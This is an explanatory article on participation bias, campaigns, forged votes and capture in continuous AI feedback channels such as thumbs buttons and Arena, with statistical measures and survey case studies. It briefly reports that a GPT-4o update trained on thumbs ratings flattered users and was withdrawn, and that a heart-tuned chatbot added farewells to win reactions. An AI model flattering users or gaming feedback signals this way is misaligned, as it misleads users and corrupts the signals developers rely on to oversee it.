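# Participation bias and capture in continuous public feedback channels for AI

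## What continuous feedback channels are and how they can mislead

A continuous feedback channel lets the public send opinions about an AI system with no closing date, and the operator uses the results repeatedly. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers are the most familiar example. Companies use such channels to find faults, compare versions of a model and train new ones, and a public body can use one to learn where AI systems cause trouble. In an opinion survey, by contrast, a researcher chooses whom to ask, and an ordinary government consultation ends on a set date.

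Feedback from real use is worth collecting because it is cheap and comes from real tasks. Developers have long paid annotators to judge a model's answers against written guidelines, but Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that these judgments may not match everyday users' priorities. However, users decide for themselves whether to send feedback, and few do. On the Meta chatbot that Han and colleagues studied, about 0.1% of messages received the heart-shaped "Love" reaction. Users who send feedback may differ from those who don't, and a determined group may learn to steer the result.

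### The main kinds of channel

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback from users, most often through thumbs ratings. Nearly all of the 32 invited complaints, but fewer invited praise or asked for as much detail about it. When a user rates a response, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* page. A rating also allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* page.

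In head-to-head voting, people compare two answers. The best-known case is Arena, a public website. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, picks the better one and then sees the models' names. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of many paired contests into one score per competitor, much as chess ratings do. Visitors may vote as often as they like. In June 2026, in *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes and compared voting on the site to democracy.

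Some channels don't require users to give a deliberate opinion. Han and colleagues list several signals that can stand in for a rating: whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the following day. Cursor, an AI coding tool, converted users' interactions with its model into training signals and produced a new version every five hours. People don't have to choose to comment in these channels, but they still choose whether to use the product and how much.

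A standing comment form invites written opinions on the rules a developer sets for its model, such as when the model should refuse a request. The nearest example is a form that OpenAI opened when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) recount in *Constraining Participation* that the company asked for free-text reports of risks and harms and offered winning entrants $500 in credits. Unlike a standing form, it closed after about a month and asked about bad outputs rather than the rules themselves.

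Complaint portals take reports of a specific harm or breach of law. Frik and colleagues found that some products had a separate entry point for legal complaints, and that filing one usually took more steps and more reading than giving ordinary feedback. The extra effort probably means that fewer people file complaints, and that those who do have stronger grievances.

All of these channels miss some people. ChatGPT's buttons accept feedback only from someone who has prompted the system, as Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, so a tenant whose landlord uses it to write letters has no button to press. Anthropic lets the owner of a business account switch off the thumbs buttons for every member, which can exclude a whole workplace.

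### From one thumbs-down to a released model

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a recipe, finds the reply too long and clicks thumbs-down. The company logs the click with the conversation, and engineers later draw a dataset from the log. Han and colleagues describe this step in detail for heart reactions, and the same method can handle thumbs. They assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the latest prompt, the model's response and a label of 1 if the user left a heart or 0 if not. Because hearts were so rare, the researchers raised their share of the data to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate. The zeros included responses that users had not reacted to at all, so the labels did not distinguish contented users who never clicked from irritated ones.

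The next step is preference tuning, which trains a language model to make responses that people rated well more likely and responses they rated badly less likely. Given a prompt, a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers to shift those probabilities. People cannot rate every answer the model produces during training, so engineers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rating. Han and colleagues built a reward model that estimated the probability that a response in a given conversation would receive a heart. During tuning, the language model wrote four candidate responses at a time, the reward model scored them, and the language model learned from the selected response. A penalty kept it from drifting far from its starting point. The tuning target also included separate reward models for helpfulness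 and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, while hearts had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3.

The complaint about the recipe therefore affects more than that recipe. If enough long answers get a thumbs-down, the reward model will predict low ratings for long answers in general, and the tuned model will write shorter ones for millions of people who never rated an answer.

Before release, the company tests the trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test in which a small number of users receive the new version while the company compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Clicks can therefore be used both to train the model and to test it. If the people who click differ from other users, a model trained to please them will tend to do well on a test that relies on their ratings. OpenAI says thumbs data is often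 useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it had added that data as a training signal in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

### Uneven turnout, campaigns and forgeries

A hypothetical AI assistant has 10 million weekly users, and each week 1% of them, or 100,000 people, vote on whether its default answers should be shorter. Opinion among the 10 million is evenly divided, but one week the tally is 55,000 votes for shorter answers and 45,000 against. At least three different events could have produced this result.

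Perhaps nobody organised anything. Users who want shorter answers are a little more annoyed than the rest, so 1.1% of them vote, against 0.9% of the others. With 5 million people on each side, that gives 55,000 and 45,000. This is participation bias: the difference between what participants say and what the whole affected population would say, caused by who chooses to take part. Here it amounts to 5 percentage points. In general, if a share *p* of the population supports a change, and supporters vote at rate *r* and opponents at rate *s*, then supporters make up

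*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

of the votes. This equals *p* when the two rates are equal. Otherwise the result depends on the ratio of *r* to *s*, so doubling both rates doubles the number of votes and leaves the error where it was.

Or perhaps both sides vote at 0.9%, giving 45,000 votes each, and then an association of people who use the assistant on small screens asks its members to vote, and 10,000 more do. These extra votes are campaign responses, which are submissions by real people that an organisation prompted or drafted. Turnout is again uneven, this time because the association mobilised one side. But all 10,000 are users with a view, and the association may be repairing a gap if its members had been missing from earlier votes. The operator has to decide how much mobilised opinion should count, since there is no fraud to remove.

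The remaining possibility is that someone writes a program that casts 10,000 votes through accounts posing as separate people. These votes are forged submissions, which are sent under a false or stolen identity or by a program of this kind. The 90,000 real voters in the invented vote are split evenly, so there is no participation bias, and the whole error disappears once the operator finds and deletes the forgeries. The UK government encountered forged submissions in its 2023 consultation on vaping.

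The tally is the same in each case, but the right response differs. Giving extra weight to under-represented kinds of user can correct uneven turnout if the operator knows which differences between people matter, but the same weighting may amplify forged accounts. Deleting submissions that look alike removes some forgeries, but it also removes submissions from members of an association who copied a template. The common word "brigading" means many people or accounts acting together to push a rating, vote or comment count in one direction. It covers both campaigns and forgeries, so it does little to help an operator choose a response.

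### When bias becomes capture

Capture is a more serious charge than bias, and the term comes from the study of government agencies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) offers a now-standard definition, under which regulation is captured when it is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter and Moss allow that other interests, such as labour unions or activists, can also do the capturing. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn, show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the special interest, and show that the interest group acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. Showing that an industry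 benefits is not enough, because it may benefit by coincidence or through an official's mistake.

A feedback channel is captured when a group gains lasting control of its results and has different interests from the population the channel is meant to serve. The group could be a fan community, a political movement or, on a site such as Arena, a developer with models in the ranking, as well as a regulated company. With enough votes, it can control the results without help from friendly officials.

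The benchmark also changes. Writing in the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, but no statute settles how long a chatbot's answers should be. The operator of a channel can instead put the same question to a reference panel, a group drawn at random from the affected population, and compare the panel's answers with the channel's. This benchmark is in some ways better than statutes, but a majority may sincerely prefer something that harms them or others.

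Intent is harder to establish in a feedback channel than in a government agency, which leaves letters and minutes. Clicks don't record motives, and a company that strips user IDs from feedback before analysing it makes coordination harder to trace. Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are currently the more common error. That seems right for deciding when to call something capture, but it is a poor rule for deciding when to act, because an operator that waits for proof of intent may train several models on distorted results in the meantime. A measured gap between the channel's results and the panel's is enough reason to hold back a change.

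Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public still gains from the regulation but less than it should, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. The operator of a feedback channel can similarly ask whether its decisions would improve if it ignored the votes. In the example of the invented assistant, one week with 10,000 mobilised votes is not capture, but it very likely becomes capture if the same group keeps "shorter" ahead for a year while most users want the answers left alone.

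### What changes when the channel never closes

A closing date limits the damage that a skewed group of participants can do. Without one, casual participants can drift away while organised ones keep returning. For example, suppose a campaign accounts for 10,000 of the 100,000 weekly voters. If half of the other 90,000 stop voting and every campaigner stays, the campaign's share rises from 10% to 18%, even with no new recruits.

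Organised participants can also test what works and choose when to vote. A campaign aimed at an ordinary consultation has one attempt and learns the outcome afterwards, but with an open channel it can send a small batch of votes, watch the published result and adjust, or hold its votes until a week when turnout is low. Arena permits a legitimate kind of testing. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer may test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, receive their scores privately after at least 1,000 votes each, and withdraw any of them. If the developer releases only the top scorer, that variant's score partly reflects luck. Arena partly addresses this by marking the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

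As results accumulate, their volume can make a biased tally look trustworthy. A random sample of 100,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, and pooling ten weeks of such samples would reduce it to 0.1. Pooling would not reduce the 5-point participation bias in the invented vote. The accumulated results can also include outdated opinions. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT users could not revise a rating after submitting it, even if they changed their minds.

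Finally, users' feedback partly shapes the system they later judge. Users of Meta's chatbot often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In the version that Han and colleagues tuned most strongly for hearts, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the rate of hearts rose by 28%. A dataset drawn from that version would contain more farewells and more hearts than the previous one. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, this loop could repeat more than thirty times a week. Some training methods require such a loop. For its code-completion model, Cursor had to release each new version to users to collect the next round of data, which took one and a half to two hours.

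The voters change along with the system. If the operator of the invented assistant shortens its answers, some users who preferred long answers may leave, and the next vote will come from those who remain. The question also changes meaning, because "shorter" now means shorter than the new default. An operator that pools every vote since launch is therefore combining answers to different questions from different groups of users.

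## Measuring who takes part and who keeps taking part

An operator can learn a good deal about a channel from five measurements before checking whether its results are right: the response rate, the share of contributions from the most active 1% and 10% of participants, the Gini coefficient (a single number for how unequal the contributions are), retention by joining date, and the make-up of the participants compared with that of the user base. These measurements show where errors in the results are likely, but not how large they are.

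### Response rate

The response rate is the number of responses divided by the number of opportunities to respond, and it depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 19% of conversations contained at least one, and about 5% of messages received one. Comparing the 31% with another product's rate per message would be badly misleading.

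More recent figures come from narrower products. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) followed 372 randomly chosen regular users of a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, 2026) analysed Asta, an Allen Institute for AI service that finds papers and writes literature summaries. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public website where an AI system comments on research papers and visitors can like or dislike each comment.

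| Product | Source | Unit | Share that received a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI (hearts only) | Han and colleagues | Messages | About 0.1% |
| Google coding assistant | Nam and colleagues | Turns | 0.6% |
| Google coding assistant | Nam and colleagues | Conversations | 2% |
| Asta | Haddad and colleagues | Reports | Under 2% |
| AI paper reviewer | *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Comments | 2.5% |
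| BlenderBot 3 | *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* | Messages | About 5% |

In the blog post *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You*, Pan writes that 1% to 3% of interactions across AI products receive explicit feedback. Pan gives no source for this range, and no primary study appears to establish it. Measured rates per message or item run from 0.1% to about 5%, so an operator is better off measuring its own rate.

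A rate per message is also a poor measure of how many people take part. The developers in the Google sample averaged about 97 turns each. If each had taken exactly 97 turns, with an independent 0.6% chance of a rating on every turn, then 1 − 0.994⁹⁷, or about 44% of them, would have rated something. But the roughly 200 ratings fell in only about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 of the 372 developers, or 32%, rated anything. Ratings came from fewer people than they would have with an even spread, either because some developers used the assistant much more or because some were much more willing to rate.

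A low rate may mean that people can't find the feedback button. Frik and colleagues found that feedback controls were harder to discover when users had to hover over an answer, press and hold it, or open a menu. All 13 people who tested their prototype noticed thumb icons placed below an answer, but some missed those laid over an image. A few products accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone. Meta's heart required users to press and hold a message, which may explain part of its very low rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users, including 78 who had never used the built-in feedback features. The most common reason, given by 35% of those 78, was that they didn't know about the features.

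The best denominator for the participation rate is the number of answers shown with a visible feedback control. The operator should also record each design change, because moving a button can change who responds even if no one's opinion changes.

Frik and colleagues gave testers imaginary problems to report. Some of those given a potentially harmful answer or a technical fault saw the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but looked for a reporting option or customer support instead. Several assumed that the thumbs only recorded a vote. A thumbs channel may therefore have a poor response rate for the most serious problems even if its overall rate is respectable.

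### How unequal the contributions are

Suppose 100 people send 200 comments through a channel. Ninety people send one comment each, nine send five each, and one person sends 65. The most active 1% is that one person, who sent 65/200, or 32.5%, of the comments. The most active 10% is that person and the nine who sent five each, who together sent 65 + 45 = 110 comments, or 55%.

The Gini coefficient takes every participant into account. To calculate it, take each possible pair of participants, find the difference between their numbers of contributions, and add up the differences. Then divide by the number of participants times the total number of contributions:

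*G* = (sum of differences over all pairs) / (participants × contributions)

In the example, 90 × 9 = 810 pairs differ by 4, 90 pairs differ by 64, and 9 pairs differ by 60. All other pairs have equal counts. The differences sum to 3,240 + 5,760 + 540 = 9,540, so *G* = 9,540 / (100 × 200) = 0.477. A value of 0 means that everyone contributed equally, and a value near 1 means that very few people contributed almost everything.

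The top-1% share is worth reporting alongside the Gini coefficient because very different channels can have nearly the same coefficient. If 95 people send one comment each and five people send 21 each, the total is again 200, the top 10% again supply 55%, and the Gini coefficient is 0.475. But the most active person now supplies 10.5% of the comments instead of 32.5%. An operator worried about one obsessive contributor would find this second channel much less alarming, but could not distinguish it from the first using only the Gini coefficient and the top-10% share.

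These measures also depend on whether the operator counts silent users. If the operator in the original example includes 900 other users who saw the comment form and sent nothing, the Gini coefficient rises from 0.477 to 0.948, and the top 1% becomes ten people with 55% of the comments. It is often unclear whether published figures include silent users, which makes comparisons between sites unreliable.

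The best-known claim about participation inequality covers all users, including those who never contribute. Nielsen (2006), in *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality in Social Media and Online Communities*, wrote that participation "often more or less follows" a pattern in which 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% account for most contributions. This is a loose rule of thumb, and people quote it in different forms. Graham and Wright (2014), in *Discursive Equality and Everyday Talk Online*, describe a version in which 1% post, 9% edit and 90% read.

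In the studies that Graham and Wright review, a very active minority is common, but its size varies too much to assume a 90-9-1 split in a new channel. On a jihadist forum, 87% of registered members had never posted, and 1% had written more than 500 posts. In an online debate about the city of Hamburg, 20% of participants wrote 75% of the posts. On an Italian political party's forum, ten people wrote more than a quarter of over 500,000 messages.

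Graham and Wright's own case was the discussion forum of MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer finance website, with more than 25 million posts. They defined a "super-poster" on a forum of this size as anyone with more than 2,000 posts. The 2,052 super-posters, whom they put at 0.4% of users, had written 47% of the posts, or nearly 5,800 each. But 2,052 is only 0.2% of the forum's 942,588 registered users, so the 0.4% was presumably calculated from a smaller group, such as members who had posted at least once. Either way, the top 1% of users must have written at least 47% of the posts.

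Graham and Wright then read posts by 25 super-posters, chosen by taking every 80th name from the list ranked by activity. Most did not attack other members or try to stop them posting, and super-posters often played positive roles in the discussion. Heavy participation is therefore weak evidence of bad conduct. They acknowledge that a very active minority might put people off without saying anything hostile, and that reading the super-posters' messages would not detect those who stayed silent. Wright's later paper, *The impact of ‘super-participants’ on everyday political talk* (2018), found that people who posted heavily, set the agenda or moderated did affect the political discussion in a non-political forum.

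The reassuring part of these findings only partly applies to AI feedback. Someone who answers 5,000 questions on a finance forum helps 5,000 people without preventing anyone from asking another. But in a vote or a training dataset, each additional entry from one person reduces the weight of everyone else's, however polite and helpful that person is.

Public discussion of AI is sometimes spread across many people. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts to Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. To their knowledge, this is the first study to follow the forum over time. The posts came from 89,346 people, an average of 1.53 each, and the median person posted once. Only 32 people posted more than 50 times. These figures exclude very short posts, posts with almost no replies, and all comments, where regulars may be more active.

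A group can be unrepresentative even when its members contribute equally. Dai and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and call the site a highly imperfect proxy for ChatGPT's users. If every voter in the invented poll on shorter answers voted exactly once, the Gini coefficient was zero, but the tally was still 5 points off.

### Who comes back

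An operator can measure retention by grouping participants by the month they first contributed and calculating what share of each group contributes again one month later, two months later, and so on. Monthly totals don't measure retention, because a steady total could come from new people each month or from the same people every time.

Regulars can make up most of a channel's participants even when few newcomers stay. Suppose 1,000 new people vote each month, and a tenth of them keep voting every month after that. In the twelfth month there are 1,000 newcomers and 11 × 100 = 1,100 returning voters, so regulars are 52% of that month's voters.

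The ChatGPT forum shows a different pattern, with first-time posters writing around half of each day's posts throughout the three years. Wikis, websites that members write and edit together, are a less encouraging precedent. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) studied 683 wikis and found that control tended to become more concentrated as the number of contributors grew. The wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators, so early leaders kept their position as the membership expanded. Wiki administrators have formal powers that someone clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button lacks, so the comparison fits a standing comment form better, especially one where experienced volunteers sort or moderate the submissions.

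People who stop using an assistant also stop rating it, so retention in the product matters too. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how much they used the chatbot that first day. A thumbs-down ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 7% lower odds of staying, while the same increase in the ratio of hearts went with 8% higher odds. Similarly, Nam and colleagues found that Google developers whose prompts sounded more negative in one four-week period were less likely to return in the next, though the correlation was only 0.15.

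Both effects are small, and neither result shows that a bad experience caused anyone to leave, but the effects are in the same direction. If dissatisfied users leave faster, approval can rise even if the product doesn't improve. An operator can check for this by calculating the approval rate separately for each group of users who joined around the same time.

The same caution applies to trends in rated conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes people who click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button as a self-selected subset and warns against comparing rates in their conversations with rates in general traffic. It still treats trends within the rated conversations as informative. That is reasonable as long as the mix of raters stays fairly stable, which only retention and composition figures can confirm.

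### Whether participants resemble the user base

To measure who takes part, an operator can divide the share of participants who have a given trait by the share of all users who have it. If daily users make up 60% of raters and 20% of all users, the ratio is 3. Companies already have data on several useful traits for both raters and non-raters, such as frequency of use, language, device and account type.

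Research on local government offers a good model for measuring who takes part. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) used the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts to identify people who spoke about housing, and matched them to the voter file. Speakers were more likely to be older, male, homeowners, long-time residents and voters in local elections. They also opposed new housing much more often than the general public did. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes far less time than speaking at a meeting, so the skew among raters may well be milder. Filing a complaint through a portal that asks for several pages of detail takes effort closer to that of speaking at a meeting.

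No comparable check exists for the users of a major chatbot. Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 people in May 2023 comes closest. They recruited through their own social media accounts, forums for AI developers and ChatGPT users, and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. More than three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Most had given feedback: 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written comments.

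Within this group, daily users were more likely than others to click the thumbs buttons, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, at 0.17 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demographic groups mostly gave similar kinds of feedback, although written comments varied by region. Among those who wrote comments, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu say their sample does not represent ChatGPT's users or those who give feedback, because figures on either group are not freely available. The survey suggests which traits to check, but OpenAI would have to check them.

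*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, compared 129 people who finished the questionnaire with 108 who only partly completed it. Of those who finished, 81% used AI daily, compared with 29% of the others. The two groups' average satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of the partial responses included a rating of it, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

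*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found almost no skew in who kept sharing data. It started with 767 people on Prolific who had already provided ChatGPT histories and demographic details, and compared the 425 who supplied further records with the 342 who did not. The median was about a quarter of a conversation per day in both groups, and differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were small. However, everyone in the comparison had already agreed to share data once, and most of the selection had probably happened by then. An operator that compares its panel of regular volunteers with people who nearly joined it could miss selection in the same way.

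The operators of compar:IA, the French government's voting site, cannot make these comparisons. The site opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 250,000 votes and 300,000 unique visitors by February 2026. The site requires no account and collects no names, email addresses or demographic details, only short-term session IDs. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot describe their voters by age, profession or education, or weight the votes to correct an imbalance.

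The compar:IA team believes that its voters lean towards people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces this. Science and education together account for 32% of prompts, which is consistent with heavy classroom use. People may also avoid asking professional questions on a site that can publish their prompts. In 2026 the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA through Pix, a national digital skills platform. This influx could change the site's weekly ranking of models even if the models stayed the same, and the team would have no record of which votes came from students.

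The averages don't show how votes were spread across visitors either. The totals work out to fewer than one vote per visitor, which could mean that most visitors voted once or that a few thousand enthusiasts cast nearly all the votes.

### What a channel must log, and what that costs in privacy

Each measurement needs a particular kind of record.

| Measurement | What the channel must log | Privacy cost |
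|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Each time a visible control appeared, as well as each click | Records the activity of people who gave no feedback |
| Top shares and Gini coefficient | A stable pseudonym for each contributor | Links all of one person's contributions |
| Retention by joining date | The date of each person's first contribution and their later activity | Preserves that link for months or years |
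| Composition | The same traits for participants and other users | Adds personal details, some of them sensitive |

Pseudonyms, such as random numbers in place of names, give people limited protection, because one conversation that identifies its writer also identifies the writer of every other conversation under the same pseudonym. compar:IA's filter detects personal data in about 5% of conversations and removes them before publication. Haddad and colleagues used pseudonyms internally to study how Asta's users changed over time, but left them out of the public dataset because they could help identify people. Outside researchers can therefore study the queries but cannot check how concentrated the use was.

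Other operators choose not to collect the data that would show who takes part. The AI paper reviewer does not track its users, so its 690 votes might have come from hundreds of people or from a few dozen. The compar:IA team avoided accounts partly to make the site easy for non-experts to use. Requiring a login would let the team count votes per person, but it would probably also change who takes part by driving away some of the casual visitors the site most needs.

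Longer storage has a similar drawback. Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, which made the trend analysis in *Who's in Charge?* possible. But longer storage also gives users who care about privacy a reason not to rate conversations, so their views may be missing from the ratings.

An operator can reduce these drawbacks by keeping counts instead of individual histories. To calculate the top shares and the Gini coefficient, it needs only the number of people who contributed once, twice, three times and so on. It could keep pseudonyms for three months, then save those totals and delete the pseudonyms. To measure retention, a user's browser could store the month of their first vote and send only that month with later votes. Anyone who clears the browser's storage would look like a newcomer, and a program casting forged votes could send any month.

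Traits such as age and occupation are harder to measure, because the operator usually has to ask about them. It can limit the intrusion by asking a random sample of raters and non-raters a few optional questions. Termignon and colleagues are considering optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. But people choose whether to answer those questions too, and if they behave like the respondents in *Beyond Benchmarks*, daily users will be far more likely to finish.

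## Estimating and correcting the error from self-selection

A channel can attract very unusual participants and still give the right answer, as long as their reasons for taking part are unrelated to their opinions on the question. If daily users vote more often than occasional ones but both groups want answers of the same length, the vote on length will still be accurate. Error arises when participation is correlated with opinion, and Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) gives an exact formula for its size.

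### Meng's identity

The formula splits the error into three factors:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

The error is the average opinion among participants minus the average in the whole population. *f* is the share of the population that responds. *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. For a yes-or-no question with a share *p* in favour, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which peaks at 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. *ρ* is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between a person's opinion and whether they respond. It is positive if supporters are more likely to respond than opponents, and zero if opinion and responding are unrelated.

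The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Each person has a number *R*, which is 1 if they respond and 0 if not, and a number *G*, which is 1 if their opinion is yes and 0 if it is no. The average opinion among respondents is the mean of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the mean of *R*. Subtracting the population mean of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so dividing by *f* gives the formula. The derivation involves no assumption about why people responded, so the formula holds for any channel where they report their opinions accurately.

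In the invented vote on shorter answers, 1.1% of one side and 0.9% of the other took part, and the tally was 5 points off. If the rates were 1.05% and 0.95% instead, the 10 million evenly divided users would cast 52,500 votes for shorter answers and 47,500 against. The tally would be 52.5%, which is 2.5 points too high.

Here *f* is 0.01, so the middle factor is √(0.99/0.01) = 9.95, and *σ* is 0.5. For a yes-or-no question, Meng shows that *ρ* equals the difference between the two response rates times √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*f*(1 − *f*))). So *ρ* is 0.001 × 0.5/0.0995, or about 0.005. Multiplying the three factors gives an error of 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. Most researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.005, but at a response rate of 1% the middle factor multiplies its effect by almost ten.

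The effective sample size expresses the same error as the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. A random sample of *m* people has an average squared error of about *σ*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the channel's squared error gives

*ρ*² × (1 − *f*)/*f* × *σ*² = *σ*²/*m*

and *σ*² cancels, leaving

*m* = *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*²

In the milder case this comes to 400, so the 100,000 votes are about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people. Meng offers a shortcut for cases where opinion is close to evenly split, 4 × (*f*/Δ)², where Δ is the difference between the two response rates. With the original rates of 1.1% and 0.9%, it gives 4 × (0.01/0.002)² = 100, so those 100,000 votes were about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people.

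### Why more votes do not help

Suppose the assistant grows to 100 million users and the response rates stay at 1.05% and 0.95%. A million people now vote, but the three factors are unchanged, so the error is still 2.5 points and the effective sample size is still 400. Only the apparent precision improves, as it does when the operator pools ten weeks of votes. Meng writes, "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and gives the example of polls before the 2016 US presidential election, which together reached perhaps 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With a *ρ* of about −0.005 for Trump supporters, which matches the size Meng found in a large survey that year, the polls' combined effective sample size was also about 400.

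A higher response rate reduces the error only if it brings the ratio of the two sides' rates closer to 1. Doubling both rates leaves the tally at 52.5%, because *ρ* rises to about 0.007 and cancels the gain from a larger *f*. If a larger button instead adds one percentage point to each side's rate, giving 2.05% and 1.95%, the error halves to 1.25 points and the effective sample size quadruples to 1,600. *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on reviews, warns that a higher volume reduces random noise but may increase selection bias.

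### The vaccine surveys

An operator cannot calculate *ρ* from the votes alone, because everyone in the data responded. It needs the true answer from another source. For example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a count of the vaccine doses given in the United States in 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

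| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it reached people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post from random addresses | About 4 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses estimated the vaccination rate about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The smallest survey's 95% confidence interval contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the CDC figure, so the smallest survey's accuracy did not come from its size. The larger survey was also less accurate in India, where *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands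 using vaccination data* found that the Facebook-based survey, with about 25,000 responses, was off by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a designed survey of about 2,700.

Both large American surveys at least invited people at random, which a thumbs button doesn't do. On the other hand, a preference for short answers is probably less closely tied to willingness to answer questions than vaccination was. The studies show how large the error can get, but an AI channel's error could be much smaller.

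Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), the designers of the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier draft of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but say they built it to detect changes and local outbreaks. They point out that the effective sample size applies only to estimating a population average. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would require a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on one of the survey's worst dates and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

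They also argue that a *ρ* calculated from the total error includes the effect of wrong answers as well as of people missing from the sample. The Axios–Ipsos survey asked whether respondents knew anyone who had been vaccinated, with "I have" as one option, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. In a feedback channel, a thumbs-down clicked to report an outage causes the same kind of error if it is counted as a vote on answer quality, and better sampling would not remove it.

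Bradley and colleagues reply that bias affects trends too, since both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The two positions can be reconciled. If supporters are always 1.105 times as likely to vote as opponents, as in the milder case, a rise in true support always raises the tally, and the operator learns the direction of the change but not its exact size. If the ratio changes over time, even the direction can be wrong. A channel is therefore more trustworthy for comparing two versions of a model over the same week, among similar users, than for learning what most users want. Even then, a version can win without being better if it affects when people click, as Meta's did when it began saying goodbye more often.

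### Extreme opinions in voluntary ratings

Self-selection can skew a vote for or against shorter answers, and when people rate something on a scale, it also leaves out many moderate ratings. *The polarity of online reviews*, a study of more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms, found that on most of them, reviews clustered at the extremes. Its experiments and surveys confirmed that people with extreme opinions were more likely to write a review, and that this made the reviews less informative.

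Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 200 love a new feature, 600 find it adequate and 200 hate it. If 10% of those with strong feelings leave a rating but only 1% of the others do, the operator receives 20 positive ratings, 6 middling ones and 20 negative ones. The average is right because the extremes balance. But the users who find the feature adequate are 60% of all users and leave only 13% of the ratings, so the operator will think that most users either love or hate it.

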